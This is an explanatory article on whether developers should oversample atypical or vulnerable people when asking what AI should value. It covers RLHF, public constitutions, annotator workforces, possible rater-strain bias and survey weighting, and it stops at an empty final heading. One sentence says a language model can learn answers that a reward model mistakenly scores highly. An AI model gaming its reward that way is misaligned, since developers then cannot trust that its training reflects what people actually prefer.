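# Deliberately oversampling atypical or vulnerable people when eliciting values for AI

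## What does it mean to ask people what AI should value, and to oversample some of them?

Value elicitation is the practice of asking people, through ratings, surveys, interviews or discussion, how an AI system should behave. Companies that build chatbots do this because a language model's basic training, called pre-training, doesn't settle that question. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, and afterwards it tends to reproduce whatever the text contained, including abuse and bad advice. Developers then choose who judges which answers are better, and train the model further towards those answers.

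Some researchers propose that developers oversample people who are unusual or at special risk when asking people what AI should value. Oversampling a group means recruiting its members in a larger proportion than their share of the population. If 2 in every 100 adults use a wheelchair, and 20 in every 100 people in a survey do, the survey oversamples wheelchair users. Whether a developer has good reason to oversample depends on how it uses the answers.

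### From an answer to a model's behaviour

People's judgments reach a model mainly as ratings of particular answers or as written principles.

Ratings come from annotators, whom a developer pays to label data or to rate or compare a model's answers. An annotator typically sees a prompt with two candidate answers and picks the better one. The record of that choice is called a preference label. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of such comparisons. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model replied with only a name, Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source because political positions change. The annotator preferred the longer reply, but the label does not record whether this was for the correct name, the caution, or both.

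*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in four steps. First, annotators rank possible answers. If several annotators ranked the same answers, the developer then combines their rankings. Next, the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. Finally, the developer uses the reward model's scores to adjust the language model.

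The usual reward model gives every answer a score, r, and assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If answers A and B have equal scores, each has an even chance of being preferred. If A leads by one point, it is preferred about 73% of the time, and if it leads by two points, about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the collected labels as probable as possible. In the last step, the developer trains the language model to give high-scoring answers more often, with a penalty for differing too much from the earlier model. Without the penalty, the language model can learn to produce answers that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the labels.

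The formula has no term for the person who gave the label. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, object that such methods fit an average preference and treat differences between people as noise. The choice of whom to recruit can therefore change which answer the reward model ranks first. Suppose that nine-tenths of a population prefer A to B by seven to three, while the remaining tenth prefer B by nine to one. In a proportional sample, A wins 64% of the comparisons and gets the higher score. If the developer recruits enough people from the small group for it to supply half of the labels, A wins only 40% and the reward model ranks B first, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

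In Constitutional AI, a method that the company Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model replaces many human ratings by judging which answers fit a written document. That document has since grown from a list of rules into a long explanation of the values behind them. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, after seeking comments on the draft from outside experts and earlier Claude models. Claude uses the constitution to produce training material, including rankings of possible responses. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a similar document, the Model Spec, which it describes as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance.

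Members of the public can help write such a document. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population in age, gender, income and geography. Participants used a website to vote on short statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and the like, which left 275 statements. They then selected those with the broadest support until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution at the time, and trained one research model on each constitution. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well in language and mathematics. Anthropic also added a principle on respect for disability rights, drawn from this research,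 to the constitution of its released Claude 3 models.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) combined ratings and principles. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each of a set of contentious prompts. The researchers then had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, found about 80% agreement between the two sets of rankings, and used the disagreements to propose changes to the Spec.

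### Oversampling, hand-picking and extra weight

Ordinary surveys sometimes use oversampling. Anthropic (2026) reported a survey of 51,993 Americans that YouGov, a polling company, carried out as 52 separate samples, one for each state, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico. The target was about 1,000 people in each, or about 500 in Puerto Rico and in five states with few inhabitants, such as Wyoming and Vermont. A proportional sample would have included about 110 people from Alaska, which has roughly 0.2% of the country's population, and about 3,000 from New York. The actual sample included 232 Alaskans and 1,902 New Yorkers. For the national figures, the researchers weighted the answers to match each place's real share of the population. Weights that correct for unequal chances of selection are called design weights. They allow a survey to make Alaskans more likely to take part without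 making Alaska count for more in the national result.

Like oversampling, purposive sampling brings in people whom a random draw would mostly miss. But the researcher chooses them for what they can reveal and doesn't use them to estimate the views of a population. Anthropic's *Inviting hard questions* (2026) lists, alongside the big survey, dozens of focus groups and sessions with groups whose work and traditions bear on AI. Six hospice nurses can raise a problem that a national survey would miss, though their discussion can't show what percentage of nurses, or of the public, agrees with them.

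A developer can also give some people's answers more weight without changing who is recruited. Coyne discusses jury learning, a 2022 technique in which a model learns to predict how each annotator would label a case, and the operator then decides which groups should determine the outcome and in what proportions. An operator could give disabled annotators half of the seats on such a jury even if they made up only 5% of the annotator pool. Half of the verdict would then depend on very few people's labels. Oversampling would fix this by recruiting more disabled annotators, but it wouldn't settle whether they should have half of the verdict.

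### Atypical in what respect, vulnerable to what?

Proposals of this kind often group different kinds of people together. "Atypical" here means having a specified trait, opinion or situation that is rare.

People can be atypical in their traits, their views or their situation. A woman who uses a wheelchair has a rare trait, but she may vote much as her neighbours do and want roughly what they want from a chatbot. A fit thirty-year-old man with a steady job may hold the extreme view that an AI system should carry out any request, even one for weapons instructions. A bus driver with middling views and no unusual traits may be in a rare, temporary situation, such as asking a chatbot overnight whether to keep his mother on a ventilator because the hospital needs his decision by morning.

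A developer who recruits through disability organisations will find the woman and probably neither of the men. A questionnaire that selects people with extreme scores will find the believer in total obedience. The bus driver is hard to reach by any method, because a week earlier he had no idea that he would belong to the group. Traits, opinions and situations sometimes occur together. The woman may well have views on how a chatbot talks about disability that her neighbours have never needed to form. But the extent to which people with a rare trait also hold rare opinions has to be checked in each case, and a sample selected for one cannot stand in for a sample selected for the other.

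"Vulnerable" is also ambiguous. A person may be vulnerable as a research participant, because researchers could pressure, expose or hurt them more easily than most people, or as a user, because the finished system could. A prisoner without internet access may find it hard to refuse a study that the prison authorities favour, but he has no chatbot that could mislead him. A retired accountant who lives alone and has begun to take a chatbot's advice about her heart pills can easily ignore a survey invitation, but she is vulnerable as a user. The wheelchair user need not be vulnerable in either way.

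Some people are at risk both as users of an AI system and as participants in shaping it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) says the ordinary users of these systems include people with mental health concerns who look for support and companionship. It also says that safety and moderation workers face sustained exposure to disturbing material, which may affect their own mental health. Rating answers about self-harm may hurt someone with a history of self-harm, but if the developer excludes everyone with that history, it may release a model that handles such conversations badly. The developer therefore has a reason to seek these people out, but the possible harm to them from taking part is a reason to do so carefully, or not at all.

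### Four decisions

A project that asks people what AI should value has to decide whom to ask, how many people to include from each group, how to combine their answers, and what the result will be used for. Oversampling is a choice about how many to include, but its advocates and critics are often arguing about one of the other three decisions.

Researchers have to decide whom to ask before they count anyone. Dai (2026) observes in *Who is the public?* that "the public" may mean a product's users, the people who sign up for paid studies, or anyone who wishes to report a problem, and the choice affects which concerns come up at all. A sample of users leaves out people whom Ziems and colleagues class as indirect stakeholders, such as a patient whose doctor takes notes with a language model. Entry conditions also exclude people. OpenAI required participants to read English, and Huang and colleagues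 screened out anyone unfamiliar with generative AI because pilot runs without the screen had produced poor data. They did not expect much bias from this, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. That still left out a large minority, and recruiting more people who passed the screen would not have included them.

Sampling more Alaskans or wheelchair users gives a steadier estimate of what each group thinks and makes the sample more likely to include the group's less common members. The group's influence on the result also depends on how the answers are combined.

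Huang and colleagues protected minorities at this third stage. Their method sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted and favoured statements that both groups supported, so strong dissent in the smaller group could keep out a popular statement. This protects minorities of opinion. If disabled participants were split between the two groups, the method would have given them no protection as disabled people, even on a statement about disability on which they all agreed.

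Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, show that a minority's judgments can gain influence without oversampling. A chatbot interviewed a representative sample of 500 Americans about what mattered to them in three divisive cases, one of them a request for advice about abortion. Participants then judged which of two values was wiser in each case. Values from women who had themselves sought advice about abortion often ranked highest, although the researchers had not marked anyone as an expert beforehand. However, this can only happen if such women are in the sample, and a sample of 500 may include no one with a rarer experience.

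Of the four, what the result decides is the easiest to overlook. OpenAI's researchers submitted their proposals for internal review, and the company adopted some, deferred others and set aside the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. The researchers did not check the final wording with participants. Raters can have even less influence. Coyne writes that InstructGPT's developers openly said they were aligning the 2022 OpenAI model to their own preferences, and that they marked annotators down for agreeing with them less than 75% of the time. Ziems and colleagues add that clients and project managers often choose the values that annotators must apply. Under such rules, a company that oversampled psychiatric patients could learn mainly which of them agree with it.

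Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators, and the case for oversampling depends on the role. In the first, annotators only extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers don't have time for. The best annotator is then someone who thinks as the designers do, so there is no reason to look for unusual people. In the second, annotators provide evidence about what a community believes or what does harm. In the third, they have some authority over the system as representatives of the public. Coyne thinks this role requires random or representative selection, which oversampling upsets unless a later step restores the balance.

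Leaving aside the case where annotators only echo the designers, oversampling has four possible justifications to test. First, it might give a better estimate of what people, or some group of people, think. Second, people at the extremes might reveal faults in a set of values, much as engineers find faults in a structure by loading it beyond normal use. Third, someone who lives with a condition or depends on a service may see harms that others miss. Fourth, a small group may in fairness be owed more of a say than its numbers would give it, especially if the system can harm its members more than other people.

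## Who supplies the judgments now?

Before a developer can oversample a group, it has to know how many of the group's members are already in its annotator pool. Outsiders can seldom find this out for large chatbots, and some of the most detailed accounts are four years old.

### What developers disclose

For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Among the 19 who answered a voluntary demographic survey, about three-quarters were under 35, and Filipinos and Bangladeshis each outnumbered Americans.

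Anthropic's 2022 set of preference labels, HH, also came from a small pool. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) report in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that 115 annotators made HH's 169,352 comparisons, an average of nearly 1,500 each. The comparisons were all in English, and the published data don't link them to individual annotators. A group that makes up 2% of the population would, on average, have supplied about two of those 115 people and fewer than one of OpenAI's 40.

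Developers have since become less open. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) searched the public documents on six model families (OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen) for answers to ten questions. One question was how the developer hired, selected and trained its annotators, and whether it tried to match any demographic profile. Developers mostly explained the format of the annotators' judgments. They wrote little about how they chose and trained annotators or about the annotators' backgrounds, and recent documents had especially little detail.

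In September 2026, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk still could not establish from public sources whether the people who label harmful content also rank chatbot answers, or what material a given annotator has seen (*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*). Developers also leave a growing share of the rating to models, so even a full list of annotators would not show how much their choices counted.

### An audit of published research

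Academic researchers describe their annotators more often than companies do, but they rarely say who these people are. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) audited papers from the main venues in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. They searched titles and abstracts from 2018 to 2025 for 34 terms such as "crowdworker" and "human evaluation", and found 1,995 papers, of which 1,603 contained annotation work that they could analyse. They counted 2,667 separate annotation tasks in these papers, since one paper may use different sets of annotators for different tasks.

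A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read each paper and filled in a form with 26 categories, including recruitment, pay, training and demographics. To check the model, the team filled in the same form by hand for 72 tasks in 41 other papers and settled their disagreements. The model matched the settled answers 79.9% of the time, about as often as two people working separately matched each other (79.2%).

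| Detail that authors reported | Share of tasks, 2018–2021 | Share of tasks, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the annotators came from (e.g. a crowdwork site) | 86.9% | 91.7% |
| Whether they were paid | 37.5% | 63.3% |
| Country of residence | 11.9% | 14.7% |
| Gender | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Age | 0.8% | 7.3% |
| Country of origin | 0.5% | 2.9% |
| Political orientation | 0.1% | 0.7% |

Reporting of education appears much better, rising from 22% to 47%, but the figure is inflated because the model was told to count education as reported whenever authors described their annotators as experts. The form had no category for health or disability.

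Researchers may have recorded details about their annotators that they didn't publish. But the search terms favoured papers that discuss annotation prominently, so reporting rates across the field may be lower than those found here. Papers on subjects such as hate speech and bias, where an annotator's background is most likely to matter, reported demographics somewhat more often, but their reporting overall was no better than that of other papers.

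In 2022 the conferences began using a checklist to ask authors about their annotation. Reporting was already improving, and it improved more slowly afterwards. Kunilovskaya and colleagues want researchers working on subjective questions to report annotators' age, gender, nationality and politics, but they warn against collecting sensitive data when doing so is unnecessary or unsafe. A psychiatric diagnosis is an obvious case. A developer can't count the psychiatric patients in its pool without asking, and workers may have good reason not to disclose a diagnosis.

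### The workforce

Surveys of data workers partly show who supplies these judgments. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 134 people in Kenya in December 2025, through a messaging channel organised by a workers' collective. Most were between 20 and 40 and had done data work for at least four years. Seventy-nine said they had worked directly for a large technology company, including 51 for OpenAI and 35 for Meta. The most common pay was $200 to $300 a month, against a national average of $540. Sixty people saw graphic content every day and another 25 saw it every other day, with no sign that they earned more for it. Only 33 checked user preferences, the task closest to value elicitation. Far more labelled data (120) or moderated content (67), and many did several kinds of work at once.

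WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) describes a smaller Kenyan survey, published in June, that the wage-research organisation ran with the country's Data Labelers Association. The 57 respondents were about 27 years old on average, and most had a bachelor's degree. In the previous month the men had earned about $200 from their main platform or employer, and the women about a sixth less. Allowing for hours, most earned at least the legal minimum for similar jobs. However, only two in ten men and none of the women earned what WageIndicator thinks a self-employed data worker needs to cover living and work costs. Six in ten found the work mentally exhausting. Nine in ten worried about their future, though that figure might well be lower in a calmer month. Meta had just ended its contract with Sama, a Nairobi outsourcing company, and more than 1,000 people had lost their jobs.

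*Data Work in Egypt* (Raymond, Neveux and colleagues, 2025) describes a workforce that was 76% male and 74% aged 18 to 34. Seventy per cent had at least a bachelor's degree. Workers earned an average of $59 a month on the platforms, less than half the minimum wage, but they averaged only about 12 hours a week. Their hourly earnings of $1.22 were slightly above the national average of $1.01. Nearly half had another job, yet three-quarters depended on the platforms to pay their bills. Some of the work, such as watching videos or generating fake engagement on social media, doesn't train chatbots.

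Journalists have described similar conditions elsewhere. MIT Technology Review reported in 2022 that labelling companies found educated workers who would accept low pay in Venezuela as its economy collapsed. In 2023 the Washington Post interviewed 36 workers in the Philippines for Remotasks, a Scale AI platform, and all but two said the company had delayed, reduced or cancelled payments. Rest of World wrote in 2021 about refugees doing such tasks in camps in Kenya and Lebanon. The Verge reported in 2019 that the company Vainu turned to prisoners in Finland because it could find few Finnish readers on the usual crowdwork sites, not because it was particularly interested in what prisoners think.

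Recruitment has also moved towards people with specialist knowledge. In the tasks that Kunilovskaya and colleagues audited, the share using only crowdworkers fell from 47% in 2018–2021 to 25% in 2022–2025, while the share using highly expert annotators rose from 19% to 37%. Experts can check a proof or a diagnosis, but their degrees don't make them better judges of whether a chatbot should comfort someone or challenge them. A developer that hires only doctors and programmers will still get only their preferences on that question.

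### Why an industry survey looks different

Scale AI's *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025) gives a much more positive account of the work. The consultancy Oxford Economics surveyed Americans on Outlier, another of Scale's platforms, in October 2025 and kept 914 responses. Of these respondents, 84% had at least a bachelor's degree, twice the share in the American workforce, and about 41% had a master's or a doctorate. Women made up 58% and white people about two-thirds. 94% agreed that the extra income had drawn them to the work, and 91% agreed that the flexibility had.

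The consultancy also says that 94% had other professional or academic activities, but that figure includes stay-at-home parents and carers (10%), retired people (3%) and people whose only other work was freelance (25%), most of whom were looking for a job. About 57% had a job, ran their own business or were studying. Most respondents (87%) used the money for living costs.

The surveys differ partly because they cover different jobs, such as correcting biology answers between lectures in Ohio and moderating violent videos for fifty hours a week in Kenya. They also recruited people differently. Oxford Economics emailed a random selection of Outlier's annotators, who then decided whether to reply. The Kenyan respondents were not randomly selected but came through workers' organisations, which probably attract people with grievances.

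The findings also depend on the questions asked. Oxford Economics prepared its questions in consultation with Scale and asked about motives, skills and ambitions. The researchers in Kenya asked about pay, graphic content and exhaustion. Both sets of responses may be accurate for the people who gave them, but neither can show who rated a particular chatbot's answers. Still, the American, Kenyan and Egyptian respondents are well educated, and most of them need the money.

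### Health

Workers' health is harder to trace than their pay. One of the better-studied cases is depression among workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, where psychologists often recruit participants. In *The Turker Blues* (2020), Ophir and colleagues analysed two samples of more than 2,000 workers each. After removing inattentive and fake respondents, who had inflated the apparent rate of major depression, they found that the remaining workers still had 1.6 to 3.6 times the general population's rate. Differences in demographics, health and physical activity explained about half of the gap.

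An ordinary crowdwork pool may therefore contain more depressed people than a proportional sample would. But a company that screens workers for speed and accuracy may have a different mix, and the rate of depression doesn't show how common autism, deafness or schizophrenia are. In the Outlier survey, 13% of those who valued flexible hours said they needed them to look after their health. This may reflect illness or disability, but the figure doesn't measure either. A developer can't compare depressed annotators' labels with anyone else's unless it asks annotators about depression.

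### Two datasets that recorded their annotators

PRISM and a newer public dataset, Community Alignment, show what a project can learn when it records who gave each judgment.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* through Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid studies. They paid £9 an hour, and the task took 70 minutes on average. In Britain and the United States, they asked Prolific for samples that matched the census in age, gender and ethnicity. Prolific's members elsewhere were mostly in Europe and North America, so the researchers set up 33 separate national studies with quotas to bring in similar numbers from each region of the world. The participants had been born in 75 countries but were disproportionately white, Western and educated, and the British and American samples departed somewhat from the census.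 The background questions covered religion, marital status and employment, among other things, but not disability.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues built Community Alignment with 3,603 annotators from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, hired through a data-labelling platform at $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. The full pool was uneven, so they also made subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, which together contain 2,215 people and leave out nearly four in ten annotators. The researchers avoid calling the subsets representative because they did not match them on education or region, though they had done so in a separate survey of 15,000 people.

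| | HH (2022) | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| People in balanced samples | none | 473 | 2,215 |

A balanced subset corrects a skew by leaving out people from overrepresented groups, so it can't add people who were never on the platform. Neither project set out to find particular marginalised groups, though some other projects have. A pool balanced by age, gender and ethnicity may still contain almost nobody who uses a speech device or has lived in a psychiatric ward.

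Kirk and colleagues also tested how much the choice of people matters, using the American ratings to simulate 100 people picking one model for everybody. When all 100 were white, average satisfaction across the whole population was slightly higher than when the 100 were representative, but people who were not white were worse off, which a developer looking only at the average would have missed.

Recruiting different people achieves little, however, if they all choose from the same narrow set of answers. Zhang and colleagues compared the preferences of their 15,000 survey participants with answers from 21 language models, scoring both on two scales: traditional to secular values, and security to self-expression. In English, the models' answers fitted only 41% of the human preference scores. A set of four sampled answers usually included none that leaned towards tradition. Someone who wants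 a religious reply to a question about grief can't express that by choosing among four secular ones. When the researchers told a single model to write four answers that represented diverse values, the average share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%.

### Are poor people already oversampled by accident?

If so much of this work goes to people who badly need the money, developers may already be oversampling economically vulnerable people without meaning to. Evidence from Kenya suggests this, since typical pay among Wilson's respondents was about half the national average. In Egypt, 47% of the workers' households lived on less than 8,000 pounds a month from all sources, while the minimum wage for one worker is 7,000. The case is weaker in the United States. If the work stopped, 16% of Outlier's annotators would draw on their savings and 13% would take on debt,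 but many others have careers to fall back on.

None of this shows that the pool includes poor people in general. The workers in these surveys are mostly young or middle-aged, have degrees and can work online. Someone who is poor because she is old, can't read or is too ill to sit at a computer won't be included. The workers are also vulnerable chiefly because an employer can underpay them or expose them to disturbing material. A Nairobi graduate on $250 a month may be no more likely than a London lawyer to be harmed by trusting a chatbot's advice.

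Accidental oversampling also lacks most of what makes deliberate oversampling useful. Anthropic could correct for its extra Alaskans because it knew where each respondent lived. HH's published labels can't be sorted by annotator or income, so if poorer annotators judged some answers differently, nobody using those data could detect or correct for it.

### Whose values does a label record?

Even if every annotator is poor, their labels may not reflect poor people's values, because many annotators apply someone else's. Suppose an annotator in a village with no doctor thinks a chatbot should say plainly which antibiotic to take, but the company's guidelines require her to prefer answers that send the user to a clinic. If she wants to keep the job, she will follow the guidelines, and her label will record the company's view. As the previous section mentioned, InstructGPT's developers marked annotators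 down for disagreeing with them too often.

In PRISM, by contrast, Kirk and colleagues gave participants no guidelines on what makes an answer good, because they wanted to know what different people would prefer. A developer that hopes to learn from unusual people has to let them decide for themselves what makes an answer good.

Guidelines do not fully remove personal judgment. In a 2023 project that Kunilovskaya and colleagues quote as an example of thorough reporting, Haber and colleagues hired 14 annotators, most of them Indonesian, to find online attacks in 15,000 comments. Haber's team trained the annotators and told them to follow detailed guidelines instead of their own beliefs. Three people labeled each comment, and all three agreed on whether it contained an attack in only 49.4% of cases. Some of the disagreement may reflect values, and some may come from carelessness or from comments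 that were hard to read, but the labels alone aren't enough to separate these causes.

### Could stress change the labels?

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose another way annotators' circumstances might affect a model. They hypothesize that working under prolonged strain changes how people judge answers, and they call a lasting change of this kind a rater state shift. The shift is in a person's condition while working, such as mood and attention, rather than in stable traits or convictions. An annotator might prefer one answer in a quiet week and another after a month of reading about abuse, without having changed her mind about how a chatbot should behave.

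They suggest that strained annotators would favour answers that immediately acknowledge feelings, validate the user unconditionally and delay advice. The strain could come from ranking answers to prompts about suicide or violence, or carry over from other jobs, such as content moderation. Wilson's survey makes the second source conceivable, since many of the Kenyan workers did several kinds of task.

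A simple model shows why a large number of labels would not remove the effect. Let p₀ be the chance that an unstrained annotator prefers answer A to answer B, f the fraction of labels that people give under strain, and δ the amount by which strain changes the chance of choosing A. The chance across the whole dataset is then

p = p₀ + fδ

If p₀ is 50%, a fifth of the labels come from strained annotators, and strain adds 15 percentage points to their rate, then p is 53%. Collecting ten times as many labels under the same conditions makes the estimate of 53% more precise but doesn't bring it back to 50%. If strain pushed different people in opposite directions, the changes would tend to cancel out, so the hypothesis depends on strain pushing many people the same way.

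The reward model would then score A about 0.12 points higher than B. Training the language model can enlarge the difference. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of producing A instead of B by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for departing from the earlier model. With λ at 1, the odds rise by about 13%, but with λ at 0.1 they more than triple. These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured f or δ for a real chatbot.

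Shared working conditions would add a separate problem. Annotators in the same office, with the same managers and the same disturbing prompts, may give similar answers, so each additional person adds less information. Statisticians express this as a design effect, the variance of an estimate under the actual sampling design divided by its variance under simple random sampling of the same size. For equal groups of n people it is

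design effect = 1 + (n − 1)ρ

where ρ measures how alike the members of a group are. With groups of 200 and a ρ of only 0.1, the design effect is 20.9, and 1,000 annotators give about as much information as 48 independent ones. This makes the estimate less certain but doesn't change the average shift. The value of ρ among people who rate chatbot answers is also unknown.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk admit they have no direct evidence of the effect in preference ranking. Most of what they know about strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling. The most direct of their five predictions is that the more distressing material annotators have seen, the more they prefer unconditionally validating answers. Only a company with records of each annotator's work could check this.

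Outsiders could test the other four predictions on finished models. The pattern should be strongest when users write about trauma or loneliness and nearly absent when they ask for neutral information. Models whose annotators worked under different conditions should differ most on prompts about trauma. Affected models should give more validation relative to advice, and should answer borderline messages about suicide with support more often than with a stock refusal. But a company may have made its chatbot warm on purpose, perhaps especially for lonely users, and that chatbot could match several of these predictions even if its annotators were well rested.

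Labels with times and annotator identities would be better evidence. The hypothesis would lose support if preferences stayed stable over a shift and over several months, after controlling for changes in topics, guidelines and models. A developer could go further by randomly assigning annotators to a distressing or neutral batch of prompts, then showing both groups the same pairs of answers. If the distressing batch made people choose validating answers more often, some of what the developer had recorded as human preference would be an effect of the work it assigned.

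## When does oversampling improve an estimate?

Suppose that 2% of adults have at some time been patients on a psychiatric ward. A developer wants to know how many people think a chatbot should keep a conversation about self-harm private instead of alerting someone. In a random sample of 1,000 adults, about 20 will be former patients. The usual 95% margin of error for a percentage is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

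where p is the share who say yes and n is the number of people asked. If half of the 20 say yes, the margin is 22 points, so the true share among former patients could easily be 30% or 70%. If the developer recruits 200 former patients and 800 other people instead, the margin for former patients falls to 7 points.

Asking the same 20 people more questions is a poor substitute for recruiting more people, because one person's labels tend to resemble each other. If each of the 20 rates ten pairs of answers and the correlation between one person's labels is 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, and the 200 labels carry about as much information as 54 labels from 54 people.

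### Design weights and the effective sample size

A sample with 200 former patients in it no longer resembles the population, so the developer needs design weights to estimate what adults in general think. Each person's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample:

former patients: 0.02 / 0.20 = 0.1

everyone else: 0.98 / 0.80 = 1.225

The 200 former patients then count as 20 people and the other 800 count as 980, as they would in a proportional sample.

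The overall figure becomes a little less precise, because nearly all of it now depends on 800 people instead of 980. Kalton, Brick and Lê, in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, explain how to calculate the loss with a formula from the statistician Leslie Kish. It gives the effective sample size, which is the size of the simple random sample that would be equally precise:

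effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

Here w is each person's weight and Σ sums over everyone in the sample. The weights add up to 1,000, and their squares add up to 200 × 0.1² + 800 × 1.225² = 1,202.5. The effective sample size is therefore 1,000,000 / 1,202.5, or about 832, and the design effect is 1.20. For a question that divides the population evenly, the overall margin of error grows from 3.1 to 3.4 percentage points.

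| Former patients in a sample of 1,000 | Margin for former patients | Margin for the gap between them and others | Effective sample size, whole population | Margin, whole population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21.9 | 22.1 | 1,000 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 9.8 | 10.3 | 934 | 3.2 |
| 200 | 6.9 | 7.7 | 832 | 3.4 |
| 500 | 4.4 | 6.2 | 520 | 4.3 |

Most of the benefit of oversampling comes from the first people added. Increasing the number of former patients from 20 to 100 cuts the group's margin of error by 12 points and raises the overall margin by about 0.1 points. Increasing it from 200 to 500 cuts the group's margin by only 2.5 points and raises the overall margin by nearly 1 point.

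Estimates for the whole population lose precision faster when a developer oversamples several groups. If a sample of 1,000 includes 100 people from each of five groups that each make up 2% of the population, 500 places remain for the other 90%, and the effective sample size drops to about 610. With 200 people from each group, no places remain for the other 90%. Oversampling a larger group also reduces precision more. If a developer samples a group at ten times the rate of everyone else, Kalton and colleagues put the design effect at 1.38 when the group is 5% of the population and 1.73 when it is 10%.

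A developer with more money can keep the original 1,000 people and add 180 former patients. The overall margin of error then stays at 3.1 points, but the developer has to find and interview 180 more people. Srinath (2013), in *Design Effects in Surveys that Require Oversampling of Certain Subpopulations*, worked through a similar, smaller case, adding 10 people from a group that made up a fifth of the population to a first sample of 100. Compared with a simple random sample of 110, the design effect ranged from 0.88 to 1.09, depending on how the two groups answered.

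A design effect below 1 means that the uneven sample was more precise than a simple random one. Kish's formula can never produce such a result, because it assumes that every group has the same average and the same spread of answers. Kalton and colleagues give an example with equal samples from two regions, one with 80% of the population and the other with 20%. The formula gives a design effect of 1.36. But if 5% of people in the large region and 50% in the small one have the characteristic being measured, the actual design effect is 0.67, because the extra interviews went to the region where people differed more from one another. Zipf and Valliant (2026), in *Design Effects and Effective Sample Size*, report a larger gap in a sample of mental health organisations, where those with more beds were more likely to be selected. Kish's formula gave a design effect of 6.3 for total spending, while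 a method that accounted for the link between beds and spending gave 0.7.

### What happens without the weights

Suppose that 80% of former patients and 30% of everyone else want the conversation kept private. The true figure for all adults is 0.02 × 80 + 0.98 × 30 = 31%. The sample of 200 former patients and 800 others also gives 31% with the design weights, but gives 0.20 × 80 + 0.80 × 30 = 40% without them.

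A bigger sample with the same split would still give 40%. Pew Research Center's *Oversampling is used to study small groups, not bias poll results* explains that pollsters correct for oversampling by weighting the groups back to their real size. Without this weighting, it would be fair to accuse pollsters of oversampling to tilt election polls, as Americans sometimes do.

Developers who train reward models have no such standard practice. They could multiply each label's contribution by a design weight, but only if they had recorded which group each annotator belongs to. A developer might also leave the weights out on purpose because it thinks former patients deserve more say on this question. That is a moral choice about how much each person's answer should count, and the 40% would no longer be an estimate of what adults think.

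### The best split for an overall average

In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman showed how to divide a sample between groups so that the overall average is as precise as possible. If every interview costs the same, the number of people from each group should be proportional to

group's share of the population × standard deviation of its answers

The standard deviation measures how far answers within a group typically lie from the group's average. For a yes-or-no question, it is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of the group answering yes. This is 0.5 when the group is evenly split and 0 when everyone agrees. A group should get more than its proportional share of the sample only if its members disagree with each other more than other people do.

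For former patients to deserve a fifth of the sample on these grounds, the following would have to hold, with S₁ as their standard deviation and S₂ as everyone else's:

(0.02 × S₁) / (0.98 × S₂) = 0.20 / 0.80

S₁ would then be 12.25 times S₂. Even if former patients were evenly split, only about one in 600 other people could disagree with the majority. Few questions about how a chatbot should behave are likely to produce close to that much agreement.

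In the example, 80% of former patients agree with each other and 70% of other people do, so the standard deviations are 0.40 and 0.46. Neyman's rule then gives former patients about 18 places in 1,000, slightly fewer than a proportional sample would. The number falls further if they are expensive to find, because the version of the rule in Kalton and Anderson's *Sampling Rare Populations* (1986) divides each group's allocation by the square root of the cost per person. If a former patient costs 25 times as much to recruit as anyone else, the best number is about four.

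A developer therefore has a statistical reason to oversample former patients only if it wants to know what they themselves think or how far they differ from others, not just the average view of all adults. Kalton and colleagues note a similar trade-off in countries with regions of unequal size, where a proportional sample is best for the national figure and equal numbers from each region are best for the regional ones, though a compromise may serve both reasonably well. The extra 180 people add almost nothing to a single reward model meant to fit everyone's average preference, but they help a great deal in checking whether that model ranks answers as former patients would.

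### Sampling the ends of a scale

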